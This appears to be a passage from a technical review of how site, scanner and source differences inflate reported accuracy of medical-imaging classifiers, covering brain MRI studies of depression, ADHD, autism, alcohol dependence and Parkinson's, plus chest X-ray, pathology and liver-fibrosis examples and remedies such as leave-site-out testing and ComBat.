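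The researchers split the people into two halves of 136. They drew four samples of 80 from each half, in which the people from Guy's tended to be older. They trained a model on each sample to predict age from grey-matter maps and tested it on everyone in the other half. They then repeated the procedure with training samples in which age and hospital were unrelated.

After biased training, the mean squared error was 30.1, or a typical error of 5.5 years. Always guessing the average age would give an error of about 8.1 years, so the models had still learned a good deal about ageing. Every type of model tested predicted age more accurately after unbiased training. Unbiased training also gave smaller errors in a parallel experiment that used ADNI scans and linked sex to a dementia test score.

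The bias also changed who received the worst predictions. Compared with unbiased training, errors shifted toward younger people from Guy's and older people from Hammersmith, the combinations that were rare in the biased samples. This happened even though the model received only the images, without hospital labels.

Rao and colleagues tried three remedies, and none helped much:

- Giving extra weight to people from under-represented combinations of age and hospital left the error almost unchanged, at 29.9.
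- Adding the hospital as an input raised it to 31.5.
- Subtracting the estimated effect of the hospital from each voxel raised it to 31.7 and shifted the errors in the opposite direction, which suggests that it overcorrected.

The overcorrection may occur partly because, when people at one hospital are older, the average difference between the hospitals includes some real effects of ageing, and subtracting that difference removes them too.

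They also warn against judging such a model by cross-validation within a biased sample, since the people in the test set share the bias. For example, *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) simulated a corruption in one scanner's data and tied it to the stage of disease. It measured performance with the C index, which extends the AUC to ordered stages. In pooled testing, the overall score moved by at most 0.013, while the score within the corrupted scanner rose by as much as 0.046 because the corruption helped reveal the stage. When the researchers held that scanner out of training, the score fell in every setting where they had tied the corruption to the stage.

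### How strong the link is in real datasets

The experimenters chose how strongly site was linked to outcome, so their inflation figures apply to a published diagnostic study only if its sites were similarly unbalanced. The formula for site-only accuracy gives a quick check. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018) trained a model given only the name of each person's site, and it was right 66.0% of the time in the ADHD-200 collection. The formula gives the same answer from the site counts, because giving everyone the most common label at their site is correct for 625 of 947 people. None of the 61 people at Washington University had ADHD, compared with 163 of the 263 at New York University.

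In the first release of ABIDE, the site-only model scored 55.0%. Most of the larger sites had fairly similar numbers of autistic people and controls, so site was much less useful for predicting diagnosis, despite its high Confounding Index.

Sen and colleagues' classifiers based on brain scans scored 67.4% for ADHD and 64.3% for autism. They describe both as much higher than the site-only results, which is fair for autism but not for ADHD, where the difference was 1.4 points. In a more convincing test, they reduced each test set until about half of the people at every site were patients, so that a classifier relying only on site would score 50%. Accuracy was 69.9% for ADHD and 63.5% for autism, not significantly different from before.

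So a strong link between site and diagnosis does not guarantee that a classifier will exploit it. The full ADHD test set had only 171 people and the balanced one had fewer, so the comparison could have missed a drop of several points, but not a fall to 50%. Other collections give a classifier far more opportunity to use site as a shortcut. Most of the 27 sites in *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures* had only alcohol-dependent people or only controls, and almost all the tumour-free images in the public collection used by *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) came from a single source.

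## Re-analyses of brain-based diagnosis in pooled patient data

Sen and colleagues' ADHD classifier kept its accuracy when site no longer predicted the diagnosis, but classifiers trained on several other pools of patients have lost most of their accuracy. The most useful studies report both random-split and leave-site-out results. A classifier that has learned signs of the disease should score about the same on both, apart from some loss in the leave-site-out test, where an unfamiliar scanner shifts the measurements.

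### Alcohol dependence at 27 sites

For *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures*, Hahn, Mackey and colleagues pooled scans of 2,034 people from 27 sites in ENIGMA's addiction group. They used FreeSurfer to compute 150 measures per person: the thickness and surface area of 68 cortical regions and the volumes of 14 deep structures. They set aside three sites, with 382 people, for a final test. Of the other 24 sites, five had scanned both alcohol-dependent people and controls, three only dependent people, and 16 only controls.

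The researchers trained classifiers on the five mixed sites, then added the sites with only dependent people, and finally added the sites with only controls. For the random-split test, they divided everyone into thirds, trained on two thirds and tested on the remaining third, and repeated this with 50 different divisions. For the leave-site-out test, they held out each of the five mixed sites in turn and averaged the five AUCs. An AUC can't be calculated for a site with only one group. The table gives the results for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the measures. Two other kinds of classifier had similar scores.

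| Training data | AUC, random split | AUC, site left out |
|---|---|---|
| Five mixed sites | 0.723 | 0.644 |
| Plus three sites with only dependent people | 0.907 | 0.560 |
| Plus 16 sites with only controls | 0.917 | 0.636 |

Adding the three sites where everyone was alcohol-dependent raised the random-split AUC by 0.18 but lowered the leave-site-out AUC by 0.08. The classifier was using traces of those sites' scanners to predict dependence, which worked only when the test set included people from the same sites. Someone who ran only the random-split test would have concluded that the extra patients had made a mediocre classifier excellent.

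The gap between 0.907 and 0.560 is somewhat inflated because the two tests covered different people. The random split included the easy cases from the added sites, while the leave-site-out test used only the five mixed sites. The drop from 0.644 to 0.560 is a fairer comparison because both figures come from the same five sites. It is less certain, though, because the AUC varied so much between sites that each average has a standard error of about 0.06 to 0.08. Still, all three kinds of classifier got worse, by 0.05 to 0.10, so some of the drop is probably real.

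Adding the 16 control-only sites recovered most of the loss. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the classifier benefited from more data and a better balance of cases and controls, and that having more scanners made it harder for the classifier to use any one scanner as a sign of dependence. Even so, the classifier did no better in the leave-site-out test with the full pool of 1,652 people than with the five mixed sites alone.

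Logistic regression trained on the full pool had an AUC of 0.697 at the three reserved sites. The leave-site-out estimate was closer to this figure, at 0.06 too low, while the random-split estimate was 0.22 too high. Training on only the five mixed sites gave an AUC of 0.717. With 382 people, each of these AUCs has a standard error of about 0.03, so including the 19 one-sided sites made no clear difference. Age may account for a little of the remaining performance, because the dependent people at the reserved sites were on average 2.4 years older than the controls.

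### Four measures chosen to transfer

A classifier can't use scanner traces in measures left out of its input, so Hahn and colleagues searched for a small set of measures that worked across sites. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It begins with random subsets of the 150 measures, trains a classifier on each, and scores the subset by the classifier's leave-site-out AUC at the five mixed sites. It carries the better subsets into the next round with random changes, and also favours smaller subsets. The team ran six versions of the search, kept the best 200 subsets from each, and ranked the measures by how regularly they appeared in those subsets.

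The four measures that stood out were the thickness of two frontal regions, the surface area of a temporal region, and the volume of the left putamen. Lower values of each were associated with alcohol dependence. A logistic regression using only these four had an AUC of 0.768 at the three new sites, significantly higher than the 0.697 with all 150 measures. The top three measures gave 0.782 and the top ten gave 0.741, but the team calculated these two figures after the main test and on the same people, so 0.768 is the more reliable estimate.

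Hahn and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss of site information. But a classifier with four weights is also less likely than one with 150 to fit chance patterns in its training data, which alone could improve its performance on new people. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to compare their four measures with four chosen by random-split scores. Whichever explanation is right, a classifier did transfer to new hospitals, but its AUC was well below the 0.917 from the random split.

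### Depression in 30 cohorts

Published accuracies for recognising depression from brain MRI have ranged from 53% to 91%. In *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) pooled 2,288 people with major depression and 3,077 controls from 30 ENIGMA cohorts to get a more dependable figure. They used 152 FreeSurfer measures per person and removed the linear effects of age, sex and head size.

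The team divided the people into ten groups in two ways. In the first, every group contained people from all the cohorts, and the groups had similar ages and proportions of women. In the second, each cohort stayed whole within one group, so the team always tested the classifier on cohorts that were not in its training data. They cross-validated eight types of classifier on each set of ten groups, then repeated the procedure after applying ComBat, which adjusts each measure so that the cohorts have similar averages and spreads. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the eight classifiers.

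| Test | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts mixed | 0.609 to 0.639 | 0.507 to 0.529 |
| Cohorts held out | 0.502 to 0.527 | 0.506 to 0.520 |

ComBat removed nearly all of the classifiers' above-chance accuracy in the mixed test and made no difference in the held-out test, where accuracy was already near chance. Belov and colleagues had expected ComBat to improve the classifiers.

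The proportion of participants with depression varied greatly between cohorts. It was 25% in the largest cohort and 61% in one from Munich, and four cohorts had no controls. Using only cohort membership, a model could label everyone in a cohort depressed if that cohort had a larger share of the pool's patients than of the pool's controls. Based on these counts, its balanced accuracy would be 0.67, higher than any of the eight classifiers achieved with 152 brain measures. Similarly, in Sen and colleagues' ADHD data, site alone predicted the diagnosis almost as well as brain scans did.

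To check whether the classifiers had used this shortcut, Belov and colleagues removed the link between cohort and diagnosis by dropping the cohorts without controls and equalising the numbers of patients and controls within each remaining cohort. When they reran the mixed test, accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

This is the most telling result in the study because the main change was that knowing the cohort no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. The test set still included familiar cohorts, and the brain measures were unchanged. If the researchers equalised the groups by discarding surplus people, at most 3,438 of the 5,365 remained. A smaller training set might lower accuracy slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of eight points when thousands of people remain.

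Belov and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the cohort, and its accuracy was much higher than for depression. Removing the effects of age and sex hardly changed this. They conclude that scanners and scan settings were a major source of the site effect, partly because a classifier was most accurate at predicting scanner type. This is weak evidence, because several cohorts may share a scanner type, which would leave fewer classes and make the task easier. The source of the site effect matters little for the depression result, because a classifier could exploit any difference between cohorts, whether it came from the machines or from the people.

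### Whether ComBat removed a real signal

A correction that removes differences between cohorts can also remove real effects of disease. Suppose depression thins a region of the cortex by 0.2 standard deviations. A cohort in which 61% of people are depressed would then average 0.07 standard deviations thinner than one in which 25% are, even on identical scanners. ComBat would treat that difference as a site effect. Belov and colleagues set it to preserve variation due to age, sex and head size, but not diagnosis, and they acknowledge that it may have removed weak group differences.

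The damage should be limited, though, because shifting everyone in a cohort by the same amount doesn't change the difference between its patients and controls. In the example, depressed people would still have a cortex 0.2 standard deviations thinner than controls from the same cohort, and a classifier could still use that difference.

The results without ComBat answer the objection better. With whole cohorts held out, the classifiers' balanced accuracy on uncorrected data was only about 0.51. A new scanner can shift the measurements enough to hide a real sign of disease, but the equalised test avoided that problem by using scanners included in the training data. Its accuracy, also without ComBat, was only 53%. Belov and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers within single cohorts, where neither ComBat nor differences between cohorts could interfere. Accuracy in the larger cohorts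 was between 0.50 and 0.55.

Variation between scanners could still add noise that hides a real signal, even when site and diagnosis are unrelated. Dansereau, Benhajali and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Statistical power and prediction accuracy in multisite resting-state fMRI connectivity*, using functional scans of 345 healthy young adults from eight sites. They labelled some people at each site "patients" and added an artificial disease effect to 11 of their brain connections. A classifier identified these patients less accurately when the sample came from seven sites than when it came from one, but the gap shrank as the sample grew and was small by 120 people. Functional connectivity may not behave like cortical thickness, but the result makes scanner noise a less likely explanation when a classifier trained on thousands of people fails.

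These tests have different weaknesses but produced similar results, so ComBat probably did not remove a strong signal, though a weak one may well exist. If about 3,400 people remained in the equalised test, its standard error was roughly 0.9 percentage points, which would make 53% a little better than chance. A weak signal would fit with earlier ENIGMA studies, which found average differences in brain structure between depressed people and controls that were too small to diagnose individuals.

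Site and disease effects can be hard to separate, as the ADHD and autism data show. Sen and colleagues could identify a person's site with 92% accuracy from features of their functional scans. Most of the variation between sites lay in the first few principal components, the patterns that account for the most variation in the data. When the researchers removed those components, the classifier could no longer predict the diagnosis. This alone could mean that the classifier had relied on site, or that the components also contained signs of the disorder. The classifier's accuracy stayed steady on site-balanced test sets, which favours the second explanation.

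### Finer maps of the cortex

Averages over whole regions could miss small or oddly shaped changes in the brain, so much of the same team tried again with more detailed data. In *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) used data from 7,012 people at 31 sites, 2,772 of them with depression. They measured the cortex's thickness, curvature and fold depth at each of about 75,000 points. They flattened these maps into images and gave them to DenseNet, a deep neural network already trained on ordinary photographs. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that separates two groups with a single boundary.

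| Test | DenseNet | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sites mixed | 0.578 | 0.551 |
| Sites mixed, with ComBat | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Sites held out | 0.512 | 0.528 |
| Sites held out, with ComBat | 0.508 | 0.520 |

Neither the finer maps nor the deeper network helped at new sites. This makes it less likely that the earlier classifiers failed because they were too simple or because regional averages had blurred the signs of depression. There could still be a signal elsewhere in the brain, since the maps covered only the cortex.

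The mixed scores were lower than those in the 2024 study, although site alone would predict diagnosis nearly as well here as there, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 by the same calculation as before. One reason may be the absence of deep structures. In the 2024 study, the volumes of 16 such structures gave up to 0.622 in the mixed test, compared with 0.601 for 68 cortical thicknesses. Wachinger and colleagues had also found that a scan's origin is easier to predict from volumes than from thicknesses.

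ComBat reduced the support vector machine's accuracy to chance but barely affected DenseNet, which still scored 0.561 with sites mixed. If that accuracy had come from general signs of depression, some of it should have carried over to new sites, where DenseNet scored 0.508. More likely, ComBat did not remove all the site effects. ComBat corrects the average and spread of each measurement separately, but a deep network can also identify a scanner from how neighbouring measurements vary together. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

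### Parkinson's disease on 11 scanners

Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, pooled scans of 216 patients with Parkinson's disease and 156 healthy volunteers from 11 scanners and held out 71 people for testing. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.902 on the test set, but it depended on a version of ComBat that used each person's diagnosis to decide which differences to preserve. Correcting the test scans therefore required the diagnoses the classifier was supposed to predict, which is data leakage.

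When ComBat did not receive the diagnosis, the best classifier had a test AUC of 0.550, compared with 0.438 without ComBat. With only 71 people, the standard error is about 0.07, so neither result differs clearly from guessing, and the comparison can't show whether ComBat helped. The test scans also came from the same 11 scanners as the training scans, so even these figures don't measure performance on a new scanner.

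Saqib and Horovitz also trained a separate classifier for each scanner. The AUC averaged 0.65 but ranged from 0.49 to 1.00. The highest score came from a dataset of 42 people, and a study of that dataset alone could have reported perfect classification. The researchers suspect that the classifier had fitted chance patterns. A classifier trained on data from all the scanners without ComBat had an AUC of 0.564 on the same dataset.

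Differences between the patients probably explain some of the variation. On the six scanners from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, patients had been diagnosed less than a year earlier on average, and the single-scanner AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.62. On three scanners at the US National Institutes of Health, patients had lived with the disease for about seven to nine years, and the AUCs were between 0.62 and 0.77. A longer illness leaves more damage to detect, so the poor results in the full pool may be due as much to early disease and a small sample as to site effects. They are weaker evidence against diagnosis by MRI than the depression results.

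### Diagnoses that transferred to new sites

Anatomical scans contain some information about bipolar disorder that transfers between sites. In *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, Nunes, Schnack and colleagues (2018) analysed 853 patients and 2,167 controls from 13 ENIGMA sites. Accuracy was 65.2% with sites pooled and 58.7% when each site was held out in turn for testing. Calling everyone healthy would be 72% accurate, so these figures are hard to interpret without the AUC, which was 0.71 in the pooled test. Classifiers trained at single sites ranged from 45% to 81% in accuracy, much like the single-scanner classifiers for Parkinson's disease.

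Results were more negative for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Structural neuroimaging biomarkers for obsessive-compulsive disorder in the ENIGMA-OCD consortium*, Bruin, Taylor and colleagues (2020) analysed scans of 2,304 patients and 2,068 controls. Earlier studies, mostly from single centres, had reported accuracies of 66% to 100%, but these classifiers did no better than chance on data from sites not used in training. Classifiers performed fairly well when the researchers grouped patients by medication use, and they conclude that medication is associated with widespread differences in brain anatomy.

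However, medication can also be linked to site. In Goya-Maldonado and colleagues' pool, all 39 patients from Cardiff took antidepressants, while none of the 77 from the University of California, San Francisco did. When Belov and colleagues compared patients on antidepressants with controls, balanced accuracy was 0.716 with cohorts mixed, the highest for any of their subgroups, but only 0.560 with cohorts held out. Apparent effects of medication therefore need leave-site-out testing, just as apparent effects of disease do.

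Classifiers for schizophrenia have transferred better to new sites than those for depression. *Normative age-related structural brain deviations underlying psychopathology* (2026) measured how far each person's brain structure departed from the norm for their age. It reports that a random forest trained on these deviations had a balanced accuracy of 69.4% in ordinary cross-validation and 65.3% at held-out sites. The random forest scored between 63% and 69% at each of the four sites, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels mostly scored between 46% and 54%. This strengthens the case against a strong anatomical signal in depression, because it shows that leave-site-out testing can detect a moderate signal in brain structure when there is one.

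Several recent studies using functional scans report little or no loss in performance at new sites. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* used REST-meta-MDD, a large collection of scans of people with depression. *A lightweight, end-to-end explainable, and generalized attention-based graph neural network model* classified autism from connections between brain regions, measured over 20- or 30-second windows. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* combined functional and anatomical scans to classify ADHD.

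| Disorder | Accuracy, sites mixed | Accuracy, sites held out |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 67.8% | 66.2% |
| Autism, 30-second windows | 81% | 78% |
| Autism, 20-second windows | 82% | 85% |
| ADHD | 74.8% | 76.5% |

The small gap for depression makes sense because the sites had similar numbers of patients and controls. *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification* (2025) lists these numbers for sites in the same collection, and most are close to equal. Across 14 of those sites, guessing the more common label at each site would be right for only 54% of people. Recognising the site would therefore have added little to a classifier's accuracy, and little would be lost when it was tested at a new site. The paper's own model was between 68% and 73% accurate at the four held-out sites with more than 100 people, and its highest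 accuracy, 86.5%, was at a site with 37 people.

The ADHD figure covers the five sites that had both patients and controls. The paper reasonably argues that site was not the main source of the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier relying mainly on site should have got worse when a whole site was missing from training, and this one did not. But the figures are plain accuracies, so they also depend on the proportion of patients at each site.

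Results for autism have improved. Sen and colleagues cite a study by Abraham and colleagues that reached 66.8% in leave-site-out testing on 871 people from ABIDE. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports an average of 82.0% on ABIDE's first release and better results than earlier methods at 12 of the 17 sites.

Many teams now develop their models on the same few public collections, and the choice of model can greatly affect accuracy. In *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, four standard classifiers were between 40% and 63% accurate at one held-out site, while the paper's new model was 80% accurate there. If researchers refine a design after seeing its scores at the held-out sites, those sites no longer provide an independent test. Hahn and colleagues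 avoided this problem by choosing their four measures before testing them at three sites they had not used to select them.

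## Chest X-rays, pathology slides and liver scans

A classifier can identify where a chest X-ray or pathology slide came from, even though neither is made with the magnets and pulse sequences that leave traces in MRI. It can often do this more accurately than with brain MRI. Models trained to detect disease have used information about an image's origin as a shortcut.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

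Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network for reading X-rays still worked at outside hospitals, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient network. They trained DenseNet on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia, and used Indiana's X-rays only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

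| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score overstated how well the network performed, so the drop can't all be attributed to a failure to transfer. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained at that hospital alone.

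The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares in this pool, the case came from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospitals. Zech and colleagues also tested a model that ignored the images and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

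The main harm was an inflated estimate of performance. In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals did better than either network trained on one, although Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the jointly trained network's performance ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

Next, the team varied only the pneumonia rates. Each of five new training sets had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5%.

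| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals grew, the network scored higher on the pooled test and lower in Indiana. With 39 cases, no single drop in Indiana is conclusive. But the Indiana scores fell steadily whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so unbalanced training probably made the network worse as well as inflating its pooled score.

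Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for the real difference in rates. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Differences between sites can therefore affect the labels as well as the images.

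### What identifies an X-ray's source

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, because tokens differ between hospitals. Other parts of the image were also enough. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image could each be used alone to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress the images.

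Training on images from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use differences between the machines to help predict pneumonia.

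Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 X-rays from each of four public collections: three from the United States (the NIH's, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and one from Spain (PadChest). To remove obvious clues, they converted all the images to the same size and file format. They then trained networks to name the collection from progressively less of the picture. The table gives the best network's F1 scores, which combine the share of a collection's images that the network found with the share of its guesses for that collection that were right. Random guessing would score about 25.

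| What the network received | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, with the top corners covered | 99.3 |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0 |
| Outlines of 14 body structures | 88.6 |
| Filled shapes of the same structures | 86.6 |

Covering the markers and removing everything outside the heart and lungs made almost no difference. The outlines contain no brightness or texture, so their high score suggests that patients' builds or positions differ between collections. However, a segmentation program drew the outlines, and its errors may depend on how the image looks, much as FreeSurfer's borders do. Some of the differences may also come from how the files were handled later. PadChest, the easiest collection to recognise, came from a copy that another project had already converted, and its images were smaller than the rest.

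*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect recognition of these four collections, and found that disease classifiers performed worse when applied to a different collection. These findings are consistent with each other, but a classifier can lose accuracy on new data for other reasons, such as different labelling rules.

### COVID-19 cases and controls from separate sources

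Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, and most of the available positive images came from different sources than the negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset. Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, and its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, as in the earlier example of a clinic and an institute with one scanner each.

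They also built a second dataset from two Spanish collections, PadChest for the negative images and BIMCV-COVID-19+ for the positive ones. They expected fewer shortcuts in this dataset because both collections came from the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on both.

DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 when they came from the other dataset. They describe this as losing half the performance, which is about right for the AUC's margin above chance. A 2021 news article from the Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, says accuracy fell by half, which is a different and much larger loss.

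The Spanish data did no better because they had the same basic flaw, with one collection supplying all the positives and another all the negatives. The collections also differed in the direction of the X-rays, which passed through the patient from front to back, rather than back to front, in 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited images. When they swapped the markers in one pair of positive and negative X-rays, the predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image,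 it fell only slightly and stayed near 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

The gap between scores on internal and outside data remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This makes it less likely that the gap came from differences in how visible the disease was. The journal figures probably showed severe, obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive but might have had clear lungs. Simpler networks didn't close the gap either.

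Even the outside scores may be too high, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital, and leave-site-out testing cannot expose those present at every hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in both datasets, and either could be linked to COVID-19 in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube would do well at almost any hospital but miss patients not yet treated.

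According to the Allen School article, DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors already had a laboratory test. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that he and Janizek advised having every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

Some evidence suggests that careful data collection reduces shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. Image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not think to test for.

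### Stains and scanners in pathology

To examine a tumour, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin, slices it thinly, and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then digitises the slide. Freezing and formalin leave different artefacts, the colours depend on the recipe and timing of the stains, and scanners differ in calibration and file compression.

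Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied these traces in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals. For each of six cancer types, they trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A model given the patients' clinical details instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so the recorded differences between patients explain little of the networks' success.

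A common remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each slide to match a reference. The AUC for recognising the hospital still averaged more than 0.85 with every method the team tried. Normalisation makes the average colours more alike but hardly changes the texture (how neighbouring pixels vary together). Souza and colleagues had a similar result when they matched the brightness of brain scans.

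Howard and colleagues think staining contributes more than biology to the site signatures in TCGA. To test this, they used slides from a single hospital and selected a target group that differed from the rest in tumour type, in an artificial stain, or in both. Once enough of the target slides had the stain, tumour type made little further difference to how well a network could identify them. The experiment shows that a strong stain difference can mask a biological one, but the researchers chose the size of the artificial difference. They acknowledge that scanning, tissue preparation and differences between patients could also contribute to the signatures.

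*Biased data, biased AI* later examined 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network of the same design trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with more than 86% accuracy. Training on a medical task therefore did not remove information about the institution from the features, perhaps because some institutions submitted mainly certain cancers.

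### Which tumour traits depended on the hospital

Researchers have used TCGA to train networks that predict mutations, survival and other traits from slides, often without testing the networks on outside data. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 such traits, using both standard cross-validation and what they call preserved-site cross-validation. The second method is a form of leave-site-out testing that keeps all of a hospital's slides in one of three groups, or folds.

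Keeping hospitals whole can produce lopsided folds. If one hospital supplied most of the patients with a rare mutation, for instance, they would all end up in the same fold. The researchers therefore had an optimisation program assign the hospitals so that each fold had as nearly as possible the same share of patients with the trait. In outline, such a program minimises

Σ (patients of a class in the fold − one third of all patients of that class)²

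with the sum running over folds and classes. The balance was perfect for 32 of the 58 traits. It was noticeably uneven for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed slides.

Of the 56 traits that the networks could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC when each hospital's data was kept in a single fold, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average drop across all 58 traits was 0.069, but it varied greatly between traits.

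| Trait | Cancer | AUC, hospitals shared | AUC, hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion | Lung, squamous | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression within three years | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

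The AUC hardly changed for most traits that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as the grade of head and neck or kidney tumours and the distinction between the two main forms of breast cancer. Several mutations also remained detectable, including *BRAF* in colorectal cancer, which other researchers have predicted successfully in external data. This pattern matches the experiments that deliberately linked site to outcome, in which models depended more on site when the signal was weak. Some of the genetic changes are rare, so individual scores such as 0.404 are imprecise.

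Models can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting ancestry because hospitals serve different neighbourhoods. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks from standard cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to image tiles from its patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without data from that hospital, but the comparison included only three such patients. Howard and colleagues warn that a model predicting survival could pick up ancestry in this way and reproduce existing inequalities in care.

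Preserved-site cross-validation can be too strict, as the researchers acknowledge, because it may miss a real biological link that exists at only one hospital.

### Fibrosis staging on three scanners

Liver fibrosis is scarring that can progress to cirrhosis, its final stage. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* examined 460 MRI scans from three machines and separately measured how recognisable each machine was and how well the staging models worked on a new machine.

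| Scanner | Scans | Cirrhosis | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Philips, 3 T | 157 | 38% | 35% |
| B1: Siemens, 3 T | 230 | 61% | 17% |
| B2: Siemens, 1.5 T | 73 | 52% | 7% |

One model was a deep network that took a single type of contrast-enhanced image, and the other was a random forest that took 198 measures of the liver's shape, brightness and texture from up to seven types of image. The main score was a C index that compared only patients scanned on the same machine, so a model could not raise its score by learning that cirrhosis was common among patients scanned on B1.

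With all three scanners in training, the deep network scored 0.750 and the forest 0.723, which is not a significant difference. On scanners left out of training, the deep network scored 0.646, significantly better than the forest's 0.561. Since the score excludes the simplest shortcut, the measures may relate to fibrosis differently on each scanner. A smaller training set probably explains part of the drop, because leaving out B1 removes half of the scans. But sample size alone does not easily explain why adding just 40 labelled scans from scanner A raised the forest's AUC for detecting substantial fibrosis on that scanner from 0.566 to 0.773.

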